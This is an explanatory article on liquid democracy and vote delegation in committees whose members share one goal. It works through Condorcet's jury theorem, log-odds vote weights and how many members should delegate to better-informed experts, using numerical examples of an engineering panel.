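# Liquid democracy as a way for committees with a common interest to pool information

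## The decision problem and how vote delegation works

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each member of a group can either vote on a question or delegate the vote to another member, who can cast it along with her own or pass it on. Political parties and companies have tried the system. Its supporters argue, among other things, that a group should decide better when people who know little about a question can delegate to people who know more. Whether it does depends on how many people delegate and how much more their delegates know. This is simplest to work out for a committee whose members all want the same thing.

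### A committee with one right answer

A panel of nine engineers must approve or reject an aircraft component. The correct decision is to approve it if it is sound and reject it if it is cracked, and before testing the two states are equally likely. Each engineer examines the component alone, with her own instrument, and gets private evidence that points to one of the options. Economists call this evidence a signal, and the probability that it is correct is the engineer's accuracy (many papers write "precision" or "competence"). Accuracy is above one half and is the same in both states, so an engineer with accuracy 0.6 passes 60% of sound components and rejects 60% of cracked ones. The signals are also independent given the true state. If the component is cracked, learning that one engineer missed the crack does not change the probability that another missed it too.

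*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gives every member of such a group a payoff of 1 if the decision matches the truth and 0 otherwise. The members have a common interest because they all gain exactly when the group picks the correct option, so nobody has a reason to bargain or deceive. These payoffs also treat approving a cracked part as no worse than scrapping a sound one, which no real safety panel would accept, but this simplifies the arithmetic. The measure of success is group accuracy, the probability that the committee's decision is correct.

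Members do not talk before the vote. This restriction is odd for nine people in a room, who could simply compare readings. Mooers and colleagues impose it partly because voters in large elections cannot all confer, and partly to see how delegation changes the classical results on voting.

### What majority voting already achieves

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the main classical result in 1785. Suppose every member casts one vote according to her signal and the majority decides, which we call universal voting. If all members have the same accuracy, above one half, and their signals are independent, then group accuracy rises and approaches certainty as the (odd) number of members grows.

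An engineer with accuracy 0.6 is right 60% of the time. Siscoe (2022), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, calculates how often the majority of three such engineers is right. Exactly two of them can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and all three are right with probability 0.216, so the majority is right with probability 3 × 0.144 + 0.216 = 0.648. By the same reasoning, the probability that a majority of n members with accuracy p is right is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k larger than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right.

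| Members, each with accuracy 0.6 | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 |
| 9 | 0.733 |
| 101 | 0.979 |

Adding two people to a group of odd size makes its decisions more accurate whenever each member's accuracy exceeds one half. The new votes can reverse a decision only if it was decided by one vote, that is, if one member broke a tie among the rest. In that case, if each member is right with probability 0.6, the new members correct a wrong decision when the tie-breaker was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. They overturn a right decision with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. Going from one member to three raises accuracy by exactly the difference, 0.048, from 0.600 to 0.648.

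These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If accuracy fell below one half, large majorities would be almost surely wrong. A secret ballot does not guarantee independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who do not influence one another can still make the same mistake when their votes have a common cause, such as shared evidence or methods. If nine engineers calibrated their instruments against the same faulty reference, their votes would provide much less evidence than nine independent votes.

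The assumption of equal accuracy matters most for delegation. An expert is a member whom everybody knows to be more accurate than the others, though not perfect. If an expert with accuracy 0.8 replaces one of the nine engineers and the other eight stay at 0.6, there are two cases. When the expert is right, the majority is right if at least four of the other eight are also right, which has probability 0.826. When she is wrong, at least five of the eight must be right, which has probability 0.594. Group accuracy under universal voting is therefore 0.8 × 0.826 + 0.2 × 0.594 = 0.780.

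With one vote each, the panel is slightly less accurate than the expert alone. Eight independent readings must contain some information, so the problem must be that the panel gives equal weight to evidence of unequal quality. An ideal count would weight each member's vote by her accuracy, measured as the logarithm of the odds that her signal is correct. Delegation is a cruder correction that members can make themselves by moving whole votes to the expert.

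### The rules of delegation

*Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023) sets out a complete version of the rules. After seeing her signal, each member votes for one of the two options, abstains, or names another member as her delegate. All members choose at the same time, and anyone may be a delegate, expert or not. A delegate who votes must cast all the votes she holds for the same option. If she has delegated instead, her own vote and the votes she received pass to the person she named, and so on until they reach someone who does not delegate. The option with more votes wins, and a fair coin toss settles a tie.

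Suppose Ana delegates to Ben, while Ben and Dora both delegate to Carla, the panel's expert. Carla then casts four votes: her own, Ben's, Dora's, and Ana's, which reached her through Ben. The other five engineers cast one vote each. There are still nine votes, so no tie can occur, and Carla loses only if all five oppose her.

Mooers and colleagues use a narrower rule, under which only the known experts can receive votes and each delegated vote goes to one of them at random. With a single expert, the two rules differ little, since a member who wants to delegate would choose her anyway.

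Chains can also close into a circle. If Carla named Ana in the example above, the votes of Ana, Ben and Carla would go round with nobody to cast them, and Dora's would be stuck along with them. Dhillon and colleagues count such votes as abstentions, which would leave five votes on the panel. Mooers and colleagues have them cast at random instead. The choice makes no difference to their results, because an expert gains nothing by handing her vote to somebody no better informed, and in the equilibria that Mooers and colleagues study the experts always vote. (An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no member can improve the result by changing her own choice alone.)

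People who run liquid democracy think that theorists worry too much about delegation circles. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) takes up this complaint. On a platform with a stream of decisions, a member can set a default delegation, which applies only when the member does not vote. Three colleagues who delegate in a circle then lose their votes only if none of them votes. If each of them voted on half of the decisions, independently of the others, that would happen one time in eight. A one-off committee vote, in which a member either votes or delegates, lacks this protection.

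Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation under Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments*, specify that delegating a vote conveys nothing about the delegator's signal. If Dora's instrument showed a crack and she delegates to Carla, Carla receives Dora's vote but doesn't learn of the reading.

### How delegating differs from electing and abstaining

Under liquid democracy, any member can be a delegate, and members can choose a different delegate for each decision or vote directly. In the representative democracy that Dhillon and colleagues use for comparison, the set of representatives is fixed in advance, and a voter picks one of them for all issues.

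Abstention is closer to delegation, since both let a poorly informed member step aside, and either way the panel decides without her reading. They differ in who gains her influence. If two of the ordinary engineers delegate to Carla, she holds three of the nine votes. If they abstain instead, she holds one of seven, and each remaining ordinary member gains as much weight as she does.

### Where the idea comes from

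Mooers and colleagues trace liquid democracy to Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll) in 1884 and to the economist James Miller in 1969. Dodgson's connection is the weaker one because, as Behrens (2017) points out in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, he was designing parliamentary elections and let candidates, not voters, transfer the votes they had received, so that fewer votes were wasted. Gordon Tullock proposed in 1967 that citizens could either choose a representative, whose weight would equal the number of her supporters, or represent themselves and vote "by wire". Miller's scheme is much closer to the present one. His citizens could vote directly on the major issues, delegate the minor ones for as long as they liked, and withdraw a delegation from one hour to the next. Behrens credits Bryan Ford with adding chains of delegation in the early 2000s.

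The idea became popular in Germany through the Pirate Party movement, and in 2009 Behrens and three colleagues presented LiquidFeedback, software that implements it. Google tested delegation on its internal network for three years, on questions such as the choice of food. Some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which govern themselves through votes recorded on a blockchain, also use liquid democracy. According to Mooers and colleagues, several of these control billions of dollars.

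### Pooling information and representing preferences

Supporters make different claims for delegation, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Dhillon and colleagues take two arguments from the political theorists Christian Blum and Christina Zuber. One is that delegating to better-informed people produces better decisions where an objectively correct decision exists. The other is that liquid democracy is more equal because it does not create a separate class of representatives who alone may vote on policy. In *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos draw a related distinction between epistemic models, in which voters try to uncover a truth, and preferential models, in which voters have their own wishes about the outcome or about who represents them.

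The difference affects what a delegator gives up. Suppose that a town votes on where to put a park, and a resident delegates to a neighbour who wants the same site. She loses nothing, because the neighbour casts the vote exactly as she would have. Brill and colleagues model delegation in a similar way, placing voters along a line of opinion and treating a delegate as better the closer she is to the delegator. On the engineering panel, everybody already wants the correct decision, so this kind of closeness doesn't matter, and a delegate is worth choosing only for her evidence. But a panel member who delegates gives up the use of her own evidence, which her delegate has not seen and which may support the opposite decision.

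So the common-interest model can test only the claim about information. If delegation did badly in it, the arguments from equality and representation would still stand.

### What a delegated vote gains and loses

When a committee member delegates her vote to an expert, the vote becomes more accurate, but the committee loses her signal, which is easier to overlook. For example, in a panel of one expert with accuracy 0.7 and two colleagues with accuracy 0.65, group accuracy is 0.741 if all three vote. If one colleague delegates to the expert because the expert is more accurate, group accuracy drops to 0.700, because the expert now holds two of the three votes and decides alone.

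Her mistake was to compare herself with the expert across all cases, when only a few of them affect the outcome. Economists call a member pivotal when her choice changes the group's decision, given what the others do. With three members, as Campbell and colleagues explain, the choice between voting and delegating is pivotal only if the delegator's signal disagrees with the expert's and the third member also votes against the expert. (If the delegator and the expert agree, the vote goes to the same option either way.) In the pivotal cases, two signals of accuracy 0.65 disagree with one of accuracy 0.7. The probability that the delegator and the third member are right and the expert is wrong is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.127, and the probability of the reverse is 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.086. Delegating therefore lets the expert decide the cases in which the expert is more often wrong, which lowers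 the group's probability of choosing correctly by 0.041, the difference between the two.

If the expert's accuracy is 0.8 instead of 0.7, the same delegation helps. It raises group accuracy from 0.7865 to 0.800, because her vote now deserves more weight than her two colleagues' votes combined.

Whether delegation helps also depends on how many signals it discards. If all eight ordinary engineers on the panel of nine delegate to their expert, group accuracy rises from 0.780 to 0.800. In a committee of 101 with the same expert and a hundred colleagues of accuracy 0.6, the group is right about 98% of the time if everyone votes, but would be right only 80% of the time if all hundred colleagues delegated to the expert.

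## How many votes one better-informed member should hold

In a committee of three, a single delegation lets the expert decide alone, so the committee chooses between majority voting and leaving the decision to her.

Call the expert's accuracy r and her two colleagues' accuracy q. Under universal voting the committee is right if the expert is right and at least one colleague agrees with her, or if the expert is wrong and both colleagues are right. Group accuracy is therefore r × (1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − r) × q². If the expert decides alone, group accuracy is simply r. Comparing the two, the expert alone does better exactly when

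r × (1 − q)² > (1 − r) × q².

The two sides are the probabilities of the pivotal cases met earlier, in which the expert is right against both colleagues or wrong against both. Dividing both sides by (1 − r) × (1 − q)² gives

r/(1 − r) > (q/(1 − q))².

The expert's odds of being right are r/(1 − r), and she should decide alone when they exceed the square of a colleague's odds. With q = 0.6, a colleague's odds are 1.5, the square is 2.25, and the cut-off is r = 2.25/3.25, or about 0.692. Two colleagues who agree are also right with this probability. An expert with accuracy 0.65 is more accurate than either colleague but less accurate than the two of them when they agree, so letting her decide alone would lower group accuracy from 0.672 to 0.650. Letting an expert with accuracy 0.8 decide alone would raise it from 0.744 to 0.800.

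The cut-off rises quickly as the colleagues become more accurate. It is 0.775 when their accuracy is 0.65 and 0.941 when their accuracy is 0.8. The first figure explains the results of the three-member example above, where an expert with accuracy 0.7 fell below the cut-off and one with accuracy 0.8 exceeded it.

### What a signal is worth

In larger committees, the number of votes the expert should hold depends first on how informative her signal is compared with an ordinary member's.

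Suppose the nine engineers could share all their readings. Before they do, the odds of a crack are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a report of a crack from an engineer with accuracy p multiplies these odds by p/(1 − p), the probability of such a report if there is a crack divided by its probability if there is none. A report from her that the component is sound divides the odds by the same number. Because the signals are independent given the truth, each report can be applied in turn. A report from an ordinary engineer, with accuracy 0.6, multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, and one from the expert, with accuracy 0.8, multiplies or divides them by 4.

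Suppose five ordinary engineers report a crack, while the other three and the expert report a sound component. A simple majority rejects the component by five votes to four. But the odds of a crack are 1.5⁵/(1.5³ × 4) = 0.56, so the component is sound with probability 0.64 and the panel should have approved it. If six ordinary engineers had reported a crack, against two and the expert, the odds would have been 1.5⁴/4 = 1.27, so rejecting would have been slightly better.

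Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each member's report then adds or subtracts her log-odds weight, log(p/(1 − p)), and the committee should choose the option with the larger total. No other rule for deciding from the nine signals can be right more often, because this one picks the likelier option for every combination of signals.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived these log-odds weights for groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability. Lloyd Shapley had proved the same result in 1979. When Shapley and Grofman (1984) published it in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, they noted that the mathematics was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short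 proof that pairs each possible pattern of right and wrong signals with its mirror image, in which everyone who was right is wrong and everyone who was wrong is right. A decision rule that treats the two options alike can succeed in only one pattern of each pair, and a rule using the log-odds weights always succeeds in the more probable one.

The result assumes independent signals, known accuracies and two options that are equally likely beforehand. Relaxing the last assumption doesn't change the members' weights. If 80% of components were sound, the odds would start at 4 to 1 in favour of "sound", which would count as much as a second expert reporting a sound component.

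They would also stay the same if the committee grew or its other members changed, which Shapley and Grofman call "quite counterintuitive". *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) connects this to the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the final probability does not depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. A reading therefore counts the same whether it comes first or last, and no matter who supplied the others.

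A member's power to change the decision, on the other hand, depends heavily on her colleagues. Shapley and Grofman give an example with three members whose accuracies are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, where the best member should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, simple majority voting becomes best, because the combined weight of the best member's two colleagues now exceeds hers. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, state the general condition for three members, which is that majority voting beats rule by an expert if every two members' weights add up to more than the weight of the third. When the best member's two colleagues are equally accurate, this is the cut-off derived at the start.

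For a committee with one expert, a single ratio contains everything that matters. The expert's worth, written w*, is her log-odds weight divided by an ordinary member's:

w* = log(r/(1 − r)) / log(q/(1 − q)).

The ratio w* is the number of ordinary signals that her one signal equals. The base of the logarithm cancels, so Shapley and Grofman's printing of base-10 figures as natural logarithms does not change the ratio. On the panel of nine, w* = log 4/log 1.5, or about 3.42, so it takes four colleagues to outweigh the expert, although she is only a third more accurate than they are.

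An expert with accuracy 0.8 would be worth 6.9 signals among colleagues with accuracy 0.55, but only 1.6 among colleagues with accuracy 0.7. The number of votes the expert should have therefore depends on how accurate the other members are.

### The benchmark of full pooling

Full pooling counts every signal with its correct weight, and no voting system can be more accurate. On the panel of nine, the expert's signal carries 3.42 times the weight of a colleague's, so she should prevail when her eight colleagues split evenly or 5–3 against her, and lose when they split 6–2 or worse. If she is right, the panel decides correctly when at least three of the other eight are right, which has probability 0.950. If she is wrong, at least six must be right, which has probability 0.315. Group accuracy under full pooling is 0.8 × 0.950 + 0.2 × 0.315 = 0.823.

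Universal voting reaches the correct decision with probability 0.780. It does worse than full pooling only when the other eight members split 5–3 against the expert. Full pooling follows her in these cases, but a simple majority overrules her. Such splits occur in 15.5% of decisions, and she is right in 64% of them.

The panel reaches the ceiling if the expert holds any number of votes above 2 and below 4. All of these weights give the same decisions as 3.42, because the margin among her eight colleagues is always even. Shapley and Grofman observe that optimal weights are almost never unique. With two extra votes, the expert would hold three of eleven, and the panel would pool its information fully.

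Under liquid democracy, though, the expert can gain two votes only if two colleagues give up theirs, and the committee then loses those colleagues' readings. Part of the difficulty is that members can't split their votes. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (2021) shows that a committee can reach the ceiling if votes are divisible. Each ordinary engineer would hand over about a fifth of a vote and keep the rest.

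### The rule for one expert

Dhillon and colleagues work out how many whole votes a committee should delegate when it has an odd number of members, N, one of them an expert and the rest equally accurate. In the formula, ⌊w*⌋ is w* rounded down to a whole number.

- If w* is below 2, nobody should delegate.
- If w* is 2 or more, the number of members who should delegate to the expert is ⌊w*⌋ − 1 or (N − 1)/2, whichever is smaller. Everybody else should vote according to her signal.

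The expert ends up with ⌊w*⌋ votes, including her own, unless a smaller number already gives her a majority. She has a majority once (N − 1)/2 colleagues have delegated to her, and further delegations don't affect the committee's decision.

The proof works by finding when one more delegation would be pivotal. Suppose Carla, the expert, already holds v votes, including her own, and Dora, one of the N − v ordinary members who still vote, is deciding whether to delegate to Carla too.

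1. As in the committee of three, delegating can matter only if Dora's signal disagrees with Carla's.
2. If they disagree, delegating takes one vote from the side opposing Carla and adds it to Carla's side. Since the total is odd, this reverses the decision only if Carla's side was about to lose by exactly one vote, with (N − 1)/2 votes against (N + 1)/2.
3. Every vote on the opposing side comes from an ordinary member and represents one signal, so there are (N + 1)/2 ordinary signals against Carla. Her own side's votes include the v that she casts, which leaves (N − 1)/2 − v ordinary signals in her favour. The difference is v + 1.
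4. Ordinary signals on opposite sides cancel in pairs. What remains is Carla's one signal against v + 1 ordinary ones, and the odds that Carla is right are r/(1 − r) divided by (q/(1 − q)) raised to the power v + 1.
5. These odds exceed 1 exactly when w* is greater than v + 1. In that case Dora should delegate. If w* is smaller than v + 1 she should vote, and if the two are equal it makes no difference.

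Each delegation raises v by one, so the next one has to pass a stricter test. Group accuracy therefore rises with every delegation until v reaches ⌊w*⌋, then falls until Carla has a majority. The rule thus gives the number of votes for Carla that maximizes group accuracy.

For example, in the committee of nine where Carla already holds two votes, Dora's choice matters only if five ordinary members, including Dora, oppose Carla and two support her. The two supporting signals cancel two of the opposing ones, leaving three against Carla's. Carla's signal is worth 3.42 ordinary signals, so Dora should delegate. If Carla already held three votes, four opposing signals would be left. Four is more than 3.42, so Dora should keep her vote.

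The argument so far compares only different numbers of delegations to the expert. Ordinary members could also delegate to each other or abstain, but Dhillon and colleagues show that neither improves on the rule. Their reasoning relies on the recommended arrangement making perfect use of the signals it keeps. Rounding the expert's 3.42 votes down to 3 could change a decision only if the members opposing the expert outnumbered those supporting the expert by exactly three. That would produce a tie, which is impossible with an odd number of votes.

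So an arrangement in which more members give up their votes cannot do better, because it uses fewer signals. If fewer members give up their votes, the expert holds fewer votes than her information warrants, even when she receives all of them. She would hold even fewer if some of those votes went to ordinary colleagues or were lost through abstention.

By the same reasoning, universal voting already achieves full pooling when w* is below 2. Among colleagues with accuracy 0.6, the committee loses nothing by giving an expert with accuracy 0.69 one vote like everybody else. Her extra accuracy would matter only if it could overturn a majority of two among the others, and it is too small to do that. Mooers and colleagues give a version for committees whose ordinary members vary in accuracy. With one expert and an odd number of members, delegation cannot improve on universal voting if the expert's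 signal is worth less than two signals from the least accurate member the committee could have.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove that adding two voters to a committee of odd size always makes its majority more accurate if the newcomers' combined weight exceeds the weight of the best existing member. When two ordinary members join a committee with one expert, this condition is w* < 2, the same threshold as before.

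### Why a larger committee does not need more delegations

The committee's size stops mattering in the third step of the proof. A committee of 101 has many more ordinary signals than a committee of nine, but when one delegation is pivotal, the extra signals must be almost evenly divided, so they cancel. This still leaves a disagreement between the expert and v + 1 colleagues.

The number of ordinary members who should delegate to the expert does not grow in proportion to the committee's size. If two out of eight should delegate, it does not follow that 25 out of a hundred should, because a vote in the expert's hands offsets one opposing vote and her signal is worth 3.42 ordinary signals, whatever the committee's size. This value and the figures that follow assume that her accuracy is 0.8 and her colleagues' is 0.6.

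| Members | Best number of delegations | Universal voting | Best delegation | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 74.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 75.2% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 76.6% | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| 9 | 2 | 78.0% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| 25 | 2 | 86.6% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| 101 | 2 | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.4% |

In committees of three and five, the expert gets a majority of the votes and decides alone. From seven members on, the best number of delegations stays at two. A committee of nine with two delegations is exactly as accurate as a committee of seven that pools its information fully, because the two delegators' signals go unused and the expert has the right weight relative to the six colleagues who still vote.

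The gain from delegating shrinks from 5.6 percentage points in the committee of three to less than 0.2 in the committee of 101. Grofman and colleagues reported in 1983, from work then in progress, that even ideal weights appear to improve little on simple majority rule in large groups. In the committee of 101, ideal weights improve on majority rule by about a quarter of a percentage point. An expert's extra weight changes the result only when her colleagues are nearly evenly divided, and a hundred people who are each right 60% of the time rarely split that closely.

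The accuracy at which the expert should take over completely does change with the size of the committee. If her colleagues each have an accuracy of 0.6, one of them should delegate to her once her accuracy reaches 0.692, two once it reaches 0.771, and three once it reaches 0.835. In a committee of nine, she should decide alone once her accuracy reaches 0.884, where her signal is worth as much as five of her colleagues' signals. In a committee of 101, it would have to be worth as much as 51 of them.

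### The committee of nine, one delegation at a time

If k of the eight ordinary engineers delegate, the expert holds k + 1 votes and the other 8 − k engineers cast their own. To decide correctly, the panel needs at least 4 − k of those engineers to be right if the expert is right, and at least five if she is wrong. With two delegations, the probability of a correct decision is 0.959 if she is right (at least two of six) and 0.233 if she is wrong (at least five of six), so group accuracy is 0.8 × 0.959 + 0.2 × 0.233 = 0.814.

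The table gives the results for an expert with accuracy 0.8. The last two columns show how often the most recent delegation reverses the decision, and how often the expert is right when it does.

| Delegations | Expert's votes | Group accuracy | Latest delegation reverses the decision | Expert right in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 78.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 80.7% | 9.7% | 64% |
| 2 | 3 | 81.4% | 8.2% | 54% |
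| 3 | 4 | 80.7% | 5.6% | 44% |
| 4 or more | 5 or more | 80.0% | 2.4% | 35% |

(The last two entries in the bottom row are for the fourth delegation. Later ones reverse nothing.)

Two delegations bring the panel to within a point of full pooling, at 82.3%. Most of the gain comes from the first. Universal voting most often does worse than full pooling when the ordinary engineers split 5–3 against the expert, and a single delegation corrects this whenever the delegator is one of the five.

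The third delegation is a mistake, even though it leaves the expert with a suitable weight. She has four votes against five colleagues, so she prevails when four of them oppose her and loses when all five do. That is the right outcome in both cases, because her signal is worth 3.42 of theirs. The panel makes the best use of its six remaining signals and is less accurate only because it has discarded another one. After a fourth delegation, the expert wins even when all four remaining voters oppose her, although their combined evidence is stronger than hers.

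Delegating far too many votes to this expert is still better than delegating none. Letting her decide alone is 1.4 points worse than the best arrangement, while universal voting is 3.4 points worse.

### When the expert is only slightly better

If the expert's accuracy is 0.7 instead of 0.8, her ideal weight falls to log(7/3)/log 1.5, or about 2.09 votes, so only one colleague should delegate to her.

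| Delegations | Expert's votes | Group accuracy | Latest delegation reverses the decision | Expert right in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75.7% | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 75.9% | 10.6% | 51% |
| 2 | 3 | 74.1% | 9.5% | 41% |
| 3 | 4 | 71.6% | 6.8% | 32% |
| 4 or more | 5 or more | 70.0% | 3.0% | 24% |

The one useful delegation adds 0.2 points. It reverses slightly more decisions than it did for the better expert, but this expert is right in barely more than half of those cases, so the corrections and new errors almost cancel. Full pooling would reach only 76.0%, so there was very little to gain.

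A second delegation lowers the panel's accuracy by 1.7 points, nearly nine times as much as the first raised it. If four or more colleagues delegate, accuracy is 5.7 points lower than when everyone votes. The expert is still the most accurate member, but her signal is worth only about as much as those of two of her eight colleagues.

The rule does not show how much a delegation improves accuracy, and the last one it recommends adds little when w* is just above a whole number. The recommended number of delegations rises from zero to one as w* passes 2, but at exactly 2 the committee is equally accurate with or without the delegation. The same is true of the next delegation at 3, 4 and every later threshold.

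Mooers and colleagues also find small gains in their numerical examples, where the ordinary members' accuracies vary and only the members themselves know them. Even if everyone delegates as well as possible, correct decisions become only about 1% to 3% more frequent than under universal voting, whatever the committee's size or number of experts. They note that larger gains require experts who are radically better informed than everybody else. In the panel of nine, for example, an expert with accuracy 0.9 is worth 5.4 ordinary signals and should decide alone, which raises group accuracy from 80.3% to 90.0%. In that case, however, the committee needs no careful division of votes, because it would do just as well if her colleagues all abstained.

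### Delegating only after certain signals

The rule is the best that members can do if each decides whether to delegate without regard to which option her signal favours. Dhillon and colleagues call such strategies neutral. They found an example in which members do better by treating the two options differently, even though the options are otherwise symmetrical.

In a committee of one expert with accuracy 0.8 and four colleagues with accuracy 0.6, two colleagues delegate to the expert under the rule. She then holds three of the five votes and decides alone, so group accuracy is 80%. With full pooling, the group would overrule her only when all four colleagues disagreed.

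Now suppose Ana and Ben vote to reject if they see a crack, and delegate to each other if they don't. Dora and Emil vote to approve if they see no crack, and delegate to Carla, the expert, if they see one. When Carla alone sees a crack, Ana and Ben delegate to each other, so their votes don't count, and Dora and Emil correctly outvote Carla by two to one. When Carla alone sees no crack, Dora and Emil both delegate to her, and she wrongly prevails by three votes to two. In every other case the decision follows her signal, as it should.

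The committee therefore gets one of the two exceptional cases right, whereas the rule gets neither, and group accuracy rises to 80.27%. Accuracy improves because delegating now depends on the delegator's signal, so the group still uses some of her evidence. But the gain is only about a quarter of a percentage point, and it requires four people with two different sets of instructions and a deliberate delegation circle.

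## Committees with several experts or with uninformed members

Suppose that a second engineer on the panel of nine, Felix, is as accurate as Carla. The panel then has two experts with accuracy 0.8 and seven other members with accuracy 0.6. If each expert receives one colleague's delegation, and so holds two votes, group accuracy is 85.5%, against 82.2% under universal voting. Under the single-expert rule Carla should hold three votes, but giving both experts three takes four delegations, leaves only three ordinary members voting, and yields a lower accuracy of 84.7%.

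Dhillon and colleagues prove that the tempting answer becomes correct once there are enough ordinary members. Each expert i should then receive ⌊w*(i)⌋ − 1 delegated votes, where w*(i) is that expert's own worth in ordinary signals, and everybody who doesn't delegate should vote. As with a single expert, the number of delegations does not grow with the committee. (The proof assumes an odd number of experts and an even number of ordinary members, but only for convenience.)

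If two experts have accuracy 0.8 and their colleagues have accuracy 0.6, each expert should receive two delegations under the rule. This makes the committee's decision more accurate than one delegation to each expert only when the committee has at least fifteen members.

| Members | Universal voting | One delegation to each expert | Two delegations to each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 82.2% | 85.5% | 84.7% |
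| 11 | 83.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| 13 | 83.9% | 86.8% | 86.7% |
| 15 | 84.7% | 87.4% | 87.5% |

### Why the rule needs enough ordinary members

Suppose Carla and Felix each hold two votes on the panel of nine, and Dora, one of the five ordinary members still voting, is considering delegating to Carla. Delegating changes the outcome only if Dora disagrees with Carla and Dora's side would otherwise win by five votes to four.

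If Felix agrees with Dora, the two experts' signals cancel out, leaving three ordinary signals on Dora's side and two on the other. Dora's side is right in 60% of these cases, so delegating does harm. If Felix agrees with Carla, all five ordinary voters must be opposing both experts. The experts' two signals, worth 3.42 each, outweigh the five ordinary ones, and the experts are right 68% of the time, so delegating helps. But this case occurs in only 1.0% of decisions and the harmful one in 5.5%, so on balance the delegation lowers the panel's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

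In a large committee, a lead of five among the ordinary members is nearly as common as a lead of one, so the helpful case is no longer rare. The general proof pairs cases in the same way. Each combination of signals in which one more delegation to an underweighted expert does harm is paired with another, with the other experts on opposite sides, in which it does more good. With enough ordinary members, the helpful combination is also more likely than the harmful one. The proof also rules out delegation that keeps growing with the committee, because the unused signals would eventually contain more information than all the experts together.

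Whole votes cause another problem, because a delegation to Carla raises her weight relative to Felix's as well as the ordinary members'. In the committee of fifteen, accuracy rises from 87.42% to 87.51% when Carla and Felix each go from one delegation to two. If only Carla receives a second delegation, accuracy falls to 87.35%, because two equally good experts now have unequal weights.

In a small committee, following the rule can be worse than not delegating at all. A committee of three experts with accuracy 0.7 and four ordinary members with accuracy 0.6 is right 79.0% of the time if all seven vote. Each expert's signal is worth 2.09 ordinary signals, so under the rule each expert should receive one delegated vote. The experts then hold two votes each, so any two of them form a majority and the one ordinary member still voting never affects the result. Group accuracy drops to 78.4%. Stopping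 after one or two delegations lowers accuracy further, to 78.1% or 78.2%.

### What uninformed members can contribute

These difficulties arise because the committee loses a member's own signal when she delegates. If her accuracy is 0.5, no information is lost, because her signal has a log-odds weight of zero and an ideal count would ignore it.

Suppose that Carla is the only expert, as in the original panel, but two of her eight colleagues have broken instruments that are right half the time. Group accuracy is 73.6% if all nine vote and 76.6% if the two abstain. If the two delegate to Carla, she holds three votes against six informed colleagues with one each, and accuracy rises to 81.4%, the same as fully pooling the readings from the seven working instruments.

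The same approach works for any number of experts with different accuracies. Dhillon and colleagues show that if the other members are all uninformed and there are enough of them, delegation achieves full pooling exactly. In the best equilibrium each uninformed member either abstains or always delegates to the same expert. (Where some members favour one option whatever the evidence, uninformed members can also cancel their votes.)

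A finite number of uninformed members is enough because we can multiply every expert's log-odds weight by the same large number and round down to whole votes. Rounding takes less than one vote from each expert, so it cannot reverse a decision if the multiplier is large enough that, before rounding, the stronger side always leads by more votes than there are experts. When the evidence on the two sides is exactly equal, both decisions are equally good. As the number of uninformed members grows, the ratio between any two experts' votes can approach the ratio between their weights.

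A few spare votes are often enough. Dhillon and colleagues give the example of four experts with accuracies 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. Relative to the least accurate expert, their weights are 3.42, 2.09, 1.53 and 1. The most accurate expert should therefore prevail with any one ally, because even with the weakest ally the weights are 4.42 against 3.62. She should lose, by 3.42 to 4.62, when the other three all oppose her.

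Under this rule, the committee decides correctly if the top expert and at least one of the other three members are right, or if she is wrong and the other three are all correct. Group accuracy is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.35 × 0.4) + 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.65 × 0.6) = 0.821.

The committee needs only one uninformed member to implement the best rule. If she delegates to the top expert, the four experts hold 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes. The top expert and any ally then have at least three of the five votes, and the other three experts together also have three, which is exactly what the best rule requires. Dhillon and colleagues round the weights down to 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes and conclude that the committee needs at least three uninformed members to supply the extra votes.

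| What the five members do | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five vote | 77.0% |
| The uninformed member abstains, and a coin settles ties | 77.0% |
| The top expert decides alone | 80.0% |
| The uninformed member and the weakest expert abstain | 80.7% |
| The uninformed member delegates to the top expert | 82.1% |

The first two rows match because an uninformed member's vote is itself a coin toss and matters only when the four experts split evenly, which happens in 28% of decisions. Excluding the weakest expert avoids these ties but loses an informative signal. The delegated vote instead breaks them in favour of the side with better evidence.

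Group accuracy depends on who receives the delegated vote. If the uninformed member delegates to the weakest of the four experts, accuracy falls to 73.3%, lower than if she had voted at random.

This can also work when the delegator has some information. Among the four experts, the closest split is the strongest and weakest against the other two, where the side with better evidence leads by 0.80 on the scale above. A fifth member whose signal is worth less than that, as it is for any accuracy up to 0.58, could never change the best decision. With a fifth member of accuracy 0.58, the committee is right 79.2% of the time if everybody votes and still 82.1% if she delegates to the top expert.

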